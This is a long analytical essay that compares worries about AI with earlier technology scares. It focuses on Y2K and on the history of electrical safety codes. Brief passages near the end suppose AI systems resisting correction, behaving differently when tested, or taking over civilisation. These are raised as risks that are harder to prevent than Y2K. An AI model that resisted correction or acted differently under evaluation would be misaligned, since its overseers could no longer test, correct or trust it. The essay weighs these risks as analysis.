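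Hammer cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI had the potential to "destroy humanity", and called this a sea change in less than a year. But he was comparing it with an earlier poll about data centres. People can be unconcerned about data centres and still worry about extinction, so the two polls don't show that anyone changed their mind.

Lind (2026) argued in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, amended where necessary, are enough to deal with any threat from AI, because AI is a set of tools with separate uses in medicine, commerce, defence and so on. That is a reasonable case for regulating most uses of AI sector by sector, but it doesn't depend on whether anybody has panicked.

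### Whether the objectors win

*History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, draws a different lesson from the same history. It begins with de Strata, then turns to the French statesman Malesherbes, who worried in the 18th century that people were getting their news from newspapers instead of the pulpit. Its main example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital crime.

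Transformer argues that the Luddites lost because too few people shared their interests. The textile industry employed as many as a million people, but active Luddites never numbered more than a few thousand, most of them skilled workers protecting the value of their long apprenticeships. Nearly everyone else stood to gain from cheaper cloth. Transformer expects a similar split over AI, with law students objecting to software that does a junior lawyer's work and most people welcoming lower legal fees.

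The article concedes that AI may be different. AI threatens doctors, lawyers, accountants and writers, who make up a far larger share of the population than skilled weavers did and have much more influence over politics and the press. The gap between losing old jobs and gaining new ones might also be longer this time, and perhaps nobody will be able to bridge it.

People who fail to stop a technology can still be right about its harms. De Strata failed to stop the printers, and the scribes did lose their work. The Luddites failed too, and for about three decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits rose in Britain while wages and living standards did not. If AI is dangerous, the fact that opponents of new technology nearly always fail should make people more worried, because it suggests that warnings would not stop anyone.

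A backlash can also succeed without being right. Kitson's list of overblown scares includes "Frankenfoods", the tabloid name for genetically modified crops. Major scientific bodies have found that approved GM crops are no riskier to eat than ordinary food, but European consumers and governments turned against them in the 1990s. Farmers in the European Union still grow almost none, apart from some maize, mostly in Spain.

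## What happened with Y2K: false alarm or averted disaster

Y2K differs from the scares over radio and comic books because governments and companies spent enormous sums acting on the warning before anyone could know whether it was right. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many of the people who had repaired the computers concluded that they had prevented a disaster, while many who had doubted the danger concluded that it had never existed.

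### A subtraction that came out negative

Programmers in the 1960s commonly stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1950 became 50. A punched card had room for just 80 characters, memory was expensive, and hardly anyone expected the programs to still be in use at the end of the century. Many were, and later programmers kept using two digits.

A program using two-digit years calculates someone's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For a person born in 1950, the result in 1999 was 99 − 50 = 49, which is correct. In 2000 it became 00 − 50 = −50, although the person was turning 50.

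A system could respond to such a result in three ways, all described in the final report of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up with United Nations backing to coordinate national efforts. It could stop working. It could carry on with the wrong number and pass it to other systems, corrupting their records too. Or it could keep doing its main job and lose only some information for managers, such as the correct date in a log.

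Wrong numbers could be harder to notice than a system that stopped. Scientific American's *What are the main problems with the Y2K computer crisis* describes a system that runs a safety test once 365 days have passed since the last one. After the rollover, the interval comes out negative, so the system skips the test for another hundred years.

The best repair was to expand every year to four digits, but that meant changing the stored data and every connected program. A cheaper repair was to keep two digits and add a rule for reading them, such as treating 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Finding all the dates was harder than fixing the arithmetic. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" brought the bug to wide attention, told Columbia Engineering that a bank might well have more than 50,000 programs, each feeding its results to others.

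### What it cost and what broke

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion within the federal government. Its highest worldwide figure, $500 billion, came from a *Newsweek* journalist. These totals are rough. Two research firms put American spending at $134 billion and at $150 to $225 billion, and some of the money paid for computers that businesses would soon have bought anyway.

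The committee knew of hundreds of failures in the first two months of 2000 and listed examples, though it had not been able to verify each one. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. Medicare payments worth $50 million arrived a day late, the security system at a federal building in Omaha stuck open, and a court system in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999. A nuclear plant in Ukraine lost 45% of its output. The repairs caused some failures, including one that filled the government listings in Milwaukee's telephone directory with errors.

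The list is certainly incomplete, because nobody had a reason to publicise a fault they could quietly fix. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had described many in those countries.

A more serious failure came to light only later. The software engineer Martyn Thomas recounts in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that a computer system in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate pregnant women's dates of birth in January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error emerged when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition.

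### The case for an averted disaster

The Senate committee judged that the spending had been necessary, because the consequences of inaction were "too dire to justify a lesser effort". It based this on the research and testimony available in 1998 and early 1999, so its verdict is about whether the decision was reasonable at the time. The senators did not try to show what would have happened without the repairs. They had held 35 hearings to press for those repairs, so they were partly judging their own work.

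Tests on unrepaired systems are better evidence. In mid-1998 a Swedish utility set the clocks in a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing to happen, and the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler tried the same thing at a car plant in 1997, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. About one in ten of the shop terminals that read Visa cards could not handle cards expiring after 1999. Britain's defence ministry found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing.

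Thomas, who collected these cases, had led Y2K services at the consulting firm Deloitte, and he chose striking ones. Still, they show that the faults were real and that some were in important places. They are weaker evidence of how bad the results would have been. For example, a reactor that shuts itself down fails fairly safely, and Chrysler could have propped the doors open.

The food company Kraft reported how many devices it tested, a figure missing from most of these stories. Its engineers checked 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates in some way. About 4% of those 83, or roughly three controllers, had a problem with the year 2000. Kraft checked them all because it didn't know beforehand which ones were faulty, and it had to stop any production line that it could not monitor.

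The senators had expected a quiet New Year at home but were somewhat surprised by how little went wrong abroad, where many countries had started late. They offered four explanations:

- Outsiders had poor information about how much other countries relied on computers and how much they had done to prepare.
- Late starters did a lot of work in the last two months of 1999, using methods and tools that others had already developed. Some simply set their computers' clocks back, which put the problem off.
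- Multinational companies repaired their foreign sites and pushed their host countries to prepare.
- Countries that had run out of time made contingency plans, switching to manual operation or keeping extra staff on hand, and these worked better than expected.

The second explanation has good support. In 1996, repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2, and forecasters expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools cut the price to a few pennies. A country that began late could therefore do the same work for much less money, so a country's spending is a poor measure of how much it repaired.

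### Italy, small firms and a quiet 1999

The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had predicted in 1999 that the bug might never cause problems, made the fullest case that Y2K was a false alarm. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, because places that prepared little had hardly any more trouble than places that prepared a lot.

Italy was his main example. Its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated, months before the new year, that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November a British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. Italy then had a few glitches in its courts, town halls and telephone billing, much as other countries did.

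Defenders of the repairs often say that such countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that a less advanced country should, if anything, have had more trouble, since it would be running more old software.

Italy did less than the United States to prepare, but it did not ignore the problem. Italians spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999, according to figures that Thomas quotes from the international centre. That was about $97 for each telephone line, a rough stand-in for the number of computer systems, compared with about $195 in the United States. Americans had also started earlier, so the gap in total spending was probably wider. Foreign companies helped Italy too. Motorola paid for overtime to support paging and radio networks there over New Year, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite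 wasn't worse*.

Bulgaria would have been a better example for Quiggin. It spent $2 per telephone line on the same index, about a hundredth of the American figure, and the only problem the Senate committee listed there was that some internet servers were unavailable shortly after midnight. Bulgaria depended less on computers than the United States did, but it had power stations and a telephone network, and they kept working.

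Small businesses are the other large group that did little. In December 1999, Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Millennium Bug* (1999) that there was no reason to panic. He had examined the systems of his own university, whose 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges resemble small and medium-sized firms. In a University of Cambridge press release about the work, also titled *The Millennium Bug*, he said that none of the bugs found so far would have had a serious impact even if ignored until January. He concluded that the average small business owner, who was doing nothing, "appears to be acting quite rationally". His conclusion deserves extra weight because he published it before the event.

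Robin Guenier argued the other side in *Y2K aftermath* (2000), two months after the rollover. He ran Taskforce 2000, which had warned travellers off Italy. He said small firms had simpler problems and could write invoices by hand while someone fixed the software. That is a fair explanation of why they got by, but it also supports Quiggin's view that they had been right to wait.

A stronger reply is that those who did little to prepare benefited from the work of others. According to an article in The Conversation, software companies distributed patches for the bug worldwide, so a firm that had done nothing might still have been running repaired software. Quiggin has two answers. First, Y2K campaigners had insisted on checking vast numbers of individual devices, and inspections in the United States would not have covered devices in Italy. Second, if waiting for other people's patches worked,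 Australia should have waited too.

His first answer is only partly right. A patch doesn't help with software that a bank wrote for itself, but a test of one model of lift or heart monitor covers everyone who owns that model. The second answer is good advice for one country of moderate size, but not every country could follow it, because somebody had to find the faults and write the patches. It makes sense for the most computerised countries to go first, and their bill then overstates what the whole world needed to spend.

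Quiggin's last piece of evidence was available before the rollover. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting software had to handle the new date months early. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which left about twice as many for 2000. Because no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, this ratio gave Quiggin a best estimate of zero critical failures for 2000.

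The quiet year of 1999 was good evidence against many failures in 2000 but much weaker evidence against a few. Suppose the true expected number of critical failures for 2000 was four. In Gartner's proportions, 1999 should have brought about two, and if such failures happen independently, there was still roughly a one in nine chance of seeing none. Financial years also tested financial software, but a controller that uses only the current date would not process the year 00 until midnight on 31 December. Gartner's own forecast included a separate spike for embedded systems.

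Thomas told Columbia Engineering that by late 1999 he was pretty confident all would be well, because there had been no surge in failures as the date approached. He still stockpiled dried food and filled his baths with water.

### Ten chips in a million

The most frightening forecasts were about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations, medical devices and other equipment. Engineers often could not rewrite the software on these chips and would have had to replace the equipment.

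In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3% of these chips to fail. Testing in the last three months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, according to the Senate committee. The earlier forecasts were too high by a factor of two or three thousand, an error too large to explain by ordinary caution.

The lower estimate of the failure rate for embedded systems greatly reduced the expected danger. A British government report put the number of these systems in the world at around 7 billion in 1996. At the earlier rate, at least 140 million of them would have failed at about the same time, more than anyone could have repaired. At the later rate, 70,000 would have failed, most of them presumably in places where a wrong date would do little harm. Attendees at a conference after the rollover were surprised by how few disruptions there had been, and one of their explanations was that fewer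 embedded systems were vulnerable than people had thought (George Washington University, 2017).

Quiggin thought engineers could have worked this out without the tests. A device that loses power, such as during a battery change, also loses the date. If it needed the correct date to run, it would already have failed, so a sensible designer would not build it that way.

Some designers made a mistake nearly as bad. Thomas cites an aluminium plant whose controllers subtracted the number of days so far that year from 366. On the last day of 1996, a leap year, the answer was zero, which the software could not accept. The whole system shut down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard what had happened in time to take over by hand. The case counts against Quiggin's claim that earlier leap years had caused only trivial problems. It also shows how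 well people can cope when one system fails first and its owners warn the others. Y2K threatened to remove that advantage by making everything fail on the same night.

The lower failure rate also became known too late to affect most decisions. People learned it by testing chips, and an organisation planning in 1997 could not have used a result from the end of 1999. Quiggin says that the evidence available early in 1999 should have been enough to justify a cheaper policy. The research firm International Data Corporation estimated American spending at $134 billion in total and $34 billion in 1999. If the two figures are comparable, adopting a cheaper policy at the start of that year could have saved at most about a quarter of the money.

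### When it is safe to wait for a failure

The cheaper policy was fix on failure, which means repairing a system when it breaks instead of searching for faults beforehand. People deal with most software bugs this way. Quiggin favoured a vigorous repair effort for mission-critical systems, those an organisation cannot run without, with fix on failure and watchfulness for the rest.

Quiggin found support in a report by the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which had led the American effort. In surveys before the rollover, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. The council took this as a sign that most Y2K problems could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin pointed out that this was the argument for fixing systems only when they failed.

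Waiting for a system to fail before fixing it works when somebody notices the failure quickly, the repair is quick, and the harm done in the meantime can be put right. A water bill dated 1900 meets all three conditions. The Down's syndrome screening error did not meet the first, because the results looked normal, or the third, because a corrected result months later was no use to a woman who had already given birth. Fixing on failure also requires enough available programmers, which is doubtful if thousands of firms need them in the same week.

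In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that critical systems needed repair. A software engineer who had worked on pathology laboratories commented that his team had found faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients. Quiggin replied that such programmers were right about their own systems but overlooked the cost to everyone else. At the time, Quiggin had been on the board of a government organisation that mainly produced reports, and it received official advice to check even the microwave ovens.

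The two sides are closer than they sound, since neither defends checking microwave ovens or now says that hospitals should have waited. They disagree about how many systems were critical, which was hard to tell from the outside. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. The US Defense Department did not know how many mission-critical systems it had until it had to count them for Y2K. Even Quiggin's cheaper policy would have had to start with a large, tedious survey.

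### Why so few people argued for spending less

Quiggin explains the overspending by the incentives of ordinary managers. A manager who argued for fixing systems only when they failed would get little credit for the money saved if all went well, and would take the blame if anything broke. A manager who argued for repairing everything took almost no risk. If nothing failed, the manager could say that the repairs had worked, and if something failed, that the organisation should have done more. Some consultants profited from the scare, but Quiggin doesn't think they invented it.

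The threat of lawsuits made this worse. Jurors could easily understand the bug, and a complete repair was possible, though expensive, so a company that knowingly left its software unrepaired would have had a very poor defence. Quiggin thinks this helps explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, where people rely more on lawsuits. He recommends giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did with its devil's advocate.

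This account convincingly explains why people would overspend, but not by how much they did. Managers with these incentives would have ordered full repairs whether the danger was large or small. It was also easier to test whether repairs were necessary than Quiggin's account suggests, at least for one system at a time. De Jager says he only wanted people to test their systems. He invited anyone who found nothing wrong to write an article tearing him to shreds, which Anderson more or less did.

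Guenier compared the spending to fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying just because their house didn't burn down. He pointed out that insurers were mostly unwilling to cover Y2K, but in retrospect could have made a lot of money by doing so. This suggests that people with money at stake were also uncertain, though insurers dislike any risk that might strike all their customers at once, even an unlikely one. The comparison with fire insurance also doesn't address whether the price was fair. Homeowners can judge a premium because insurers know how often houses burn down, but nobody had comparable records for Y2K. Guenier conceded that companies had perhaps spent too much.

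### Telling a prevented disaster from one that was never coming

Officials who had worked on the problem were annoyed that people called it hype when nothing happened. One at the US Treasury told Nextgov (2007) that this was ironic, because the goal had been for nothing to happen. John Koskinen, who ran the President's Council, said in American RadioWorks' *Separating Hype from Reality* that the only way to be a hero would have been for half the world to stop and then somehow get going again.

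The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention removes the visible evidence that it was needed. The paradox is real, but it doesn't show that any particular prevention was worthwhile. Koskinen maintained in USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the smooth rollover was a sign that the work had succeeded, not that the problem had never been serious. But a country that had repaired its systems well would expect a smooth rollover whether or not the problem had been serious, so the outcome doesn't show which view is right.

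Evidence that would look different if the Y2K danger had been imaginary can help answer the question. One source is places that did not prepare, as long as they depended on similar systems and had no help from places that did. Other sources are tests of unrepaired systems with the clock moved forward, and repairers' records of what each fault they found would have done. The failures that still occurred show what kind of harm an unrepaired fault could do.

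By these standards, the repairs prevented a great many failures in billing, payroll and card payments, and some dangerous ones in industry, medicine and defence, but there is little sign that they saved civilisation. If the bug could have brought down power and telephone networks generally, some countries that spent very little on repairs should have lost theirs for more than a few hours. Thomas thinks it is completely wrong to remember Y2K as a mere exaggeration, but agrees that suppliers, consultants and headline-seekers exaggerated the threat to some extent.

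Nobody knows how much of the money was wasted. Almost ten years after Y2K, Slate found that no government, company or university had studied the question since the Senate committee closed. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who had worked on the preparations, guessed that 80 to 90% of the money was well spent, while Quiggin thinks most of it was not. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and the government's only published account of the results was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

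A large organisation could easily have collected better evidence by picking a few hundred unimportant systems at random, leaving them unrepaired, and counting how many failed in January 2000.

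## Y2K in arguments about AI

People disagree about what happened on 1 January 2000 and about what it means for AI. Some writers use Y2K to dismiss fear of AI, and others use it to insist that the danger is real this time. Security experts have cited it as a model for fixing the software flaws that AI is now finding, and a historian has used it to shift attention from doomsday to everyday dependence on computers.

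### The same scare again

Kenneth Smith's *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (2026), published in November, has a subheading milder than its title, "The nation needs to modernize, but safely". That advice makes sense only if modernizing carelessly would do some harm.

Other dismissals are mostly about who profits from fear. On the right, David Strom of the website Hot Air argued in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (2026) that AI panic, like those earlier crises, leads to controls that benefit elites and not the public. On the left, Egberto Willies accepted in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* (2026) that the bug was real, but said that fear of it had created a spending frenzy and that corporations were now profiting from anxiety about AI in the same way. The engineer A. Michael Noll, in *Do I Worry about AI?* (2026), listed Y2K with the internet, virtual reality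 and the metaverse, all of which "were to change everything". Y2K is an odd item in the list, which consists mostly of oversold products, because it was a fault that people had to repair.

Willies has the best historical support, since even defenders of the Y2K repairs admit that suppliers and consultants exaggerated. But overspending on a real bug doesn't show that anyone should have ignored it. Strom also sees some dangers in AI. In a second column, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), he accused AI companies of seeking a cartel that would be too big to fail, and warned that AI could give governments totalitarian control over information.

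### Real this time

Peggy Noonan's 2023 newspaper column *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real* began with an acquaintance's theory that the 21st century had been a reverse Y2K. On this theory, computers got through New Year 2000 and then did their damage slowly, through algorithms that divided people and kept children hooked. Few people took precautions, partly because 2000 had turned out all right. Noonan thought people were accepting AI just as passively. She reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had recently left Google, feared AI systems might try to take over human civilization or eliminate it.

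Noonan wrote that people had invented remedies for Y2K, which "may have saved the day", so despite her title she wasn't saying that the problem was imaginary. She contrasts a danger that people worked on with one that they are letting happen. The worry that a quiet New Year made people complacent is reasonable, but she gave no evidence that anyone ignored the harms of social media because of Y2K. Her case that AI is dangerous rests on Hinton's judgment, a warning from Henry Kissinger and her own distrust of the people who run Silicon Valley, none of which depends on Y2K.

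### A repair effort like the one in the 1990s

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. In Anthropic's tests it found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser it examined, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. It also produced 181 working attacks on part of the Firefox browser, while an earlier Anthropic model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source maintainers early access so they could repair important systems first.

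Rich Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, called the arrival of Mythos a Y2K-level moment in *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here*. He said people had handled Y2K by treating it as a systemic problem with a hard deadline and committing national resources to it, and he wanted countries to coordinate in the same way to harden critical infrastructure. Two days later, the technologist Anil Dash (2026) made a similar comparison in *Y2K 2.0*, but wrote that this time "we don't know which of our systems are still using two digits" and nobody knows the deadline.

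Mogull and Dash both recommended an effort like the one for Y2K, but doubted that anyone would provide the national leadership that effort had. Mogull thought events would move too quickly to wait for government help, and Dash expected no competent coordination from the US federal government.

Mogull's main concern was that repairing code doesn't protect anyone until the repair is installed on the machines that run it. Tens of thousands of organisations can't install patches fast enough, can't install them at all, or don't know what software they have. He also found good news in Anthropic's results. Mythos Preview identified flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed a successful remote attack, because the layers of defence that engineers had added over many years still held.

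Companies began to behave somewhat as they had in the 1990s, a parallel the economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026) drew in October in *Corporate America's AI Defense Is Starting to Borrow from the 1990s*. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. By 13 November, the number of flaws disclosed that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. *The patch tsunami is here, and it's not someone else's problem* (Selden, 2026) notes that Microsoft alone patched 1,413 in October, more than it had ever patched in a whole year.

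Hendrix and Faler also counted at least 25 names for the flood, including "vulnpocalypse" and "patchmageddon". Lindsey Cerkovnik, then an official at the US cybersecurity agency, objected that a serious threat is harder to act on if its name is silly and makes it sound unsolvable.

### Six days in November

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, several large banks, the National Security Agency and Apple had failures. Many people suspected that the repairs were causing the failures.

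The organisations' own explanations mostly don't confirm this. Michael Parekh's newsletter post on the outages, *AI* (2026), reports that Outlook and Teams failed for more than 24 hours, which Microsoft blamed on a bug in a routine rerouting of user traffic. Chase blamed a software bug in hardware on its own premises. United Airlines held about 150 flights because of equipment connected to the FAA's ageing network, and Apple said only that an internal update had gone wrong.

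The FAA's failure was the most disruptive. It stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled nearly 20,000 flights, according to Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*. Early reports disagreed about whether an old or a new router had flooded the network. On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House committee that the cause was a faulty fibre-optic line in El Dorado, Arkansas, combined with a forced router installation (Aero Crew News, *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). This was an equipment upgrade that went wrong, and Bedford did not attribute it to flaws that AI had found.

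The NSA attributed the trouble on its classified network to "scheduled routine maintenance", according to Tucker and Toropin (2026), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said staff had been patching flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and some systems had not come back up afterwards. The disruption lasted three days. AI tools had helped find serious PHP flaws the month before, but Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, wrote that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the one in question.

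Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the failures had different causes and there was no evidence of an attack. Parekh adds that bank chief executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that the outages came from rushed fixes. If that is right, some of the bank failures had the same kind of cause as the NSA's. Going by the public explanations, though, only one failure clearly came from a security repair.

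In a thread that Rajan Menon reposted, the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth plausibly argued that pressure to install fixes quickly makes them more likely to break something. Some Y2K repairs caused failures too, but engineers in the 1990s could finish a repair months early and test it by setting the clock forward. The owner of a system with a security flaw has less time, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. A national effort that only pushed people to install fixes faster could therefore cause more outages. Paying for inventories, test systems and backups would be closer to what worked in the 1990s.

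### Dependence instead of doomsday

An airline passenger stranded on 13 November depended on the FAA's routers, perhaps without ever having heard of them. The historian Zachary Loeb (2026) had argued in May, in *New Initials, Old Issues*, that Y2K revealed this kind of dependence. He says we can't learn from Y2K whether AI will end the world. He would rather ask which of today's dull technical standards will cause trouble in thirty years, and how people who refuse to use AI may come to depend on it anyway, through banks, telephone networks and other services that build it in.

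His example is the two-digit year. A US federal standard published in 1968 specified six-digit dates, with two digits for the year. A national standard of 1971 allowed people to shorten the year when the century was implied. Both standards mentioned exceptions, but two digits became normal. The computer scientist Robert Bemer warned in 1971 that shortened years called for "extreme caution", and in 1979 that programs might fail in 2000.

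Loeb worries that talk of doomsday distracts people from quieter dangers, and it may. But in the history he tells, hardly anyone acted on Bemer's calm and accurate warnings for about two decades, and most organisations started work only when the date was close and the headlines were alarming. Loeb's questions also matter to people who fear a catastrophe, because an AI system that went wrong could do more damage if power companies and banks already relied on it.

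### Feature by feature

Y2K was an unusually easy problem to prepare for. The deadline was known, and engineers knew what the fault was and how to repair it, though not everywhere it occurred. The owners of faulty systems generally wanted them fixed, and nobody was trying to make the computers fail. Software flaws found by AI share some of these features, but an AI catastrophe, in which AI systems escape human control or help someone kill vast numbers of people, shares almost none.

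| Feature of Y2K | AI-found software flaws | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known deadline | No, each flaw has its own | No |
| Known fault | Yes, once someone finds it | No, experts dispute what would go wrong |
| Known repair | Usually, but installing it is slow and can break things | No |
| Owners who wanted it fixed | Mostly, but many put it off or lack the means | Partly, since they also want to stay ahead of rivals |
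| No adversary | No, attackers look for the same flaws | No, and the system itself might resist correction |

The lack of a common deadline makes the software flaws harder to plan for. Perlroth wrote that attackers now start using a flaw an average of seven days before a fix exists, though that average can only cover flaws that attackers use. But without a single deadline, systems don't all have to fail on the same night, so the owners of one system can learn from trouble at another. The flood of patches may also be temporary. Hendrix and Faler note that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that it has peaked.

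Getting owners to fix their software is harder than it was in 1999. Shane Tews (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Is a Warning*, observes that companies have long promised to patch old systems later and often never did. Old systems can be so brittle that repairing one part breaks others. Many flaws are in open-source libraries that a few volunteers maintain, and the companies that rely on a library may assume that someone else is checking it. The approach of 2000 forced owners to stop putting off repairs, but other software flaws have no such deadline.

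The biggest difference from Y2K is that attackers exploit software flaws. According to Google figures that Selden quotes, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,477 between January and July 2026, while attackers began exploiting about 18 flaws a month. There were hundreds of disclosures for each flaw known to be in use. This ratio is less reassuring than the discovery that only about ten embedded chips in a million would fail in 2000, because attackers can choose to target a hospital or a bank, whereas nobody chose where the faulty chips would be. Dash also expects some attackers to break in and wait quietly. This undermines fix on failure, which depends on somebody noticing the failure.

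Mogull and Dash's comparison is still useful for software flaws, which have to be found and repaired, and the repairs installed, even if that work never ends. Preventing an AI catastrophe is different because nobody has a list of faulty lines of code to correct. Researchers can name ways a system might come to pursue goals that nobody intended, but they don't agree on how likely these are, and they have no repair that they know will work. Testing is also harder. Programmers could test for Y2K faults by setting a computer's clock forward, since a date field behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a capable AI system might behave differently during a test.

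The owners' incentives differ too. A bank that fixed its dates lost some money but didn't fall behind in its main business. An AI company that slows down to make its systems safer may fall behind one that doesn't. Hinton thought competition between nations made stopping AI a fantasy. Noonan replied that Americans wouldn't hunt children for sport just because China did. Her reply is a good answer to the claim that competition excuses recklessness, but it doesn't remove the pressure to compete.

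Even if the repairs averted a disaster in 2000, a similar effort might not prevent an AI disaster, because most of what made the repairs possible is missing for AI. And if Y2K was a false alarm, it doesn't follow that AI is one too. Engineers tested embedded chips and found that the danger from them was small, but no test has yet shown the same for AI.

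## Electrical codes and fire codes: the same comparisons as a case for rules

Electricity became safe enough to put in every home partly because people wrote rules for wiring and sent inspectors to enforce them. Someone who accepts that AI is the new electricity can therefore argue that AI needs rules and inspectors too. The comparison to fire supports the same argument. Sundar Pichai said that people had to overcome fire's downsides, and they did much of that through building codes.

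A safety code is a detailed set of technical rules for building or wiring. In the United States, insurers and engineers drafted most of the early codes, and cities and states later made them law. People who want governments to regulate AI can find support in this history, and so can people who would leave the job to insurers.

### A fair that insurers did not want to cover

The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed more than 17,500 buildings and killed about 300 people. Fires on that scale could bankrupt an insurer, and electricity soon became a new cause of fires. Earley (2021) recounts in *125 and Counting* that one group of insurers reported electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered. Electricians had no common rules and made up their own as they worked.

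William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected wiring for an association of fire insurers in Boston. He urged the association to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but it turned him down, according to the authorised company history, Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016). He got another chance at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where builders had run miles of wire close to walls of jute and plaster. Insurers considered refusing to cover the fair, so its director strengthened the fire department, water supply and inspections. The insurers brought Merrill in to examine the wiring, and they issued the policies partly because of his work.

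UL Research Institutes' *Our History* notes that the fair ran without a major electrical fire. But twelve firemen died in a fire at its cold storage building, which had a badly designed smokestack, so the fair's buildings needed inspecting as well as its wiring.

In 1894 Merrill opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire station with backing from insurers and some equipment manufacturers. It became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. Its first official test was of asbestos paper, which Merrill found to be fireproof, as its makers claimed, but not a proper electrical insulator. The next year he and a few assistants completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

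### How hot a wire may get

By 1896 the United States had five conflicting electrical codes. In March of that year, insurers, engineers, power companies and manufacturers met in New York to agree on a single code. The minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules record their arguments.

Two of the codes let the thickest standard wire carry 175 amperes, while a third allowed 218. The engineer A. E. Kennelly explained that a limit on current is in effect a limit on temperature, because current heats the wire. The lower figure kept the wire within about 18°F of its normal temperature, and the higher one within about 25°F. Kennelly considered a wire safe as long as a person could keep a hand closed around it, which is possible up to about 122°F. On an 86°F summer day, the wire could therefore warm by 36°F. The delegates could then discuss how much margin to leave below that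 limit and how much extra copper was worth paying for.

They also disagreed about the bare metal bars that carried current behind switchboards. James Ayer, of the power companies' association, thought owners should be free to take the risk where the voltage was low. William Brophy said Boston's wire department, which was legally responsible for electrical equipment, could not permit any device that endangered human life, because the public would blame the department for a death. Merrill, who represented the insurers, said 80% of the country's plants had uncovered bars and it would be hard to make them change. Fire insurers mainly pay for damage to buildings, so Merrill's employers had less reason than Boston's wire department to insist on covering the bars.

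The first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897, after a committee sent its draft to 1,200 people in America and Europe. It was 64 pages long, and the 2020 edition has 901. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which insurers formed in 1896 because installers were fitting sprinklers inconsistently, has published the code since 1911.

Insurers issued the *National Electrical Code* as the rules of their National Board of Fire Underwriters, as its title page shows, and it was not a law. But some governments already regulated wiring. Morris Mead of Pittsburgh, which had its own wiring ordinances, told the 1896 meeting that the rules should not rest on "Please, will you", and expected to put any new ones in the city's manual. Massachusetts already required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. States and cities across the country now adopt editions of the code into law, often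 with their own changes.

The federal government was much slower. Its Bureau of Standards did not set out rules for power stations and supply lines until 1915, and its *Proposed National Electrical Safety Code* was still a draft for discussion, marked "not for adoption".

### From the laboratory to the wall

The system that grew out of this work checks a new light switch several times. The manufacturer first sends samples to a laboratory, which tries to make them fail. UL's early engineers burned, corroded, heated and dropped the products they received, and about half passed. If a switch passes, the laboratory lists it and lets the manufacturer put a label on it. Inspectors then visit the factory to check that later switches match the samples.

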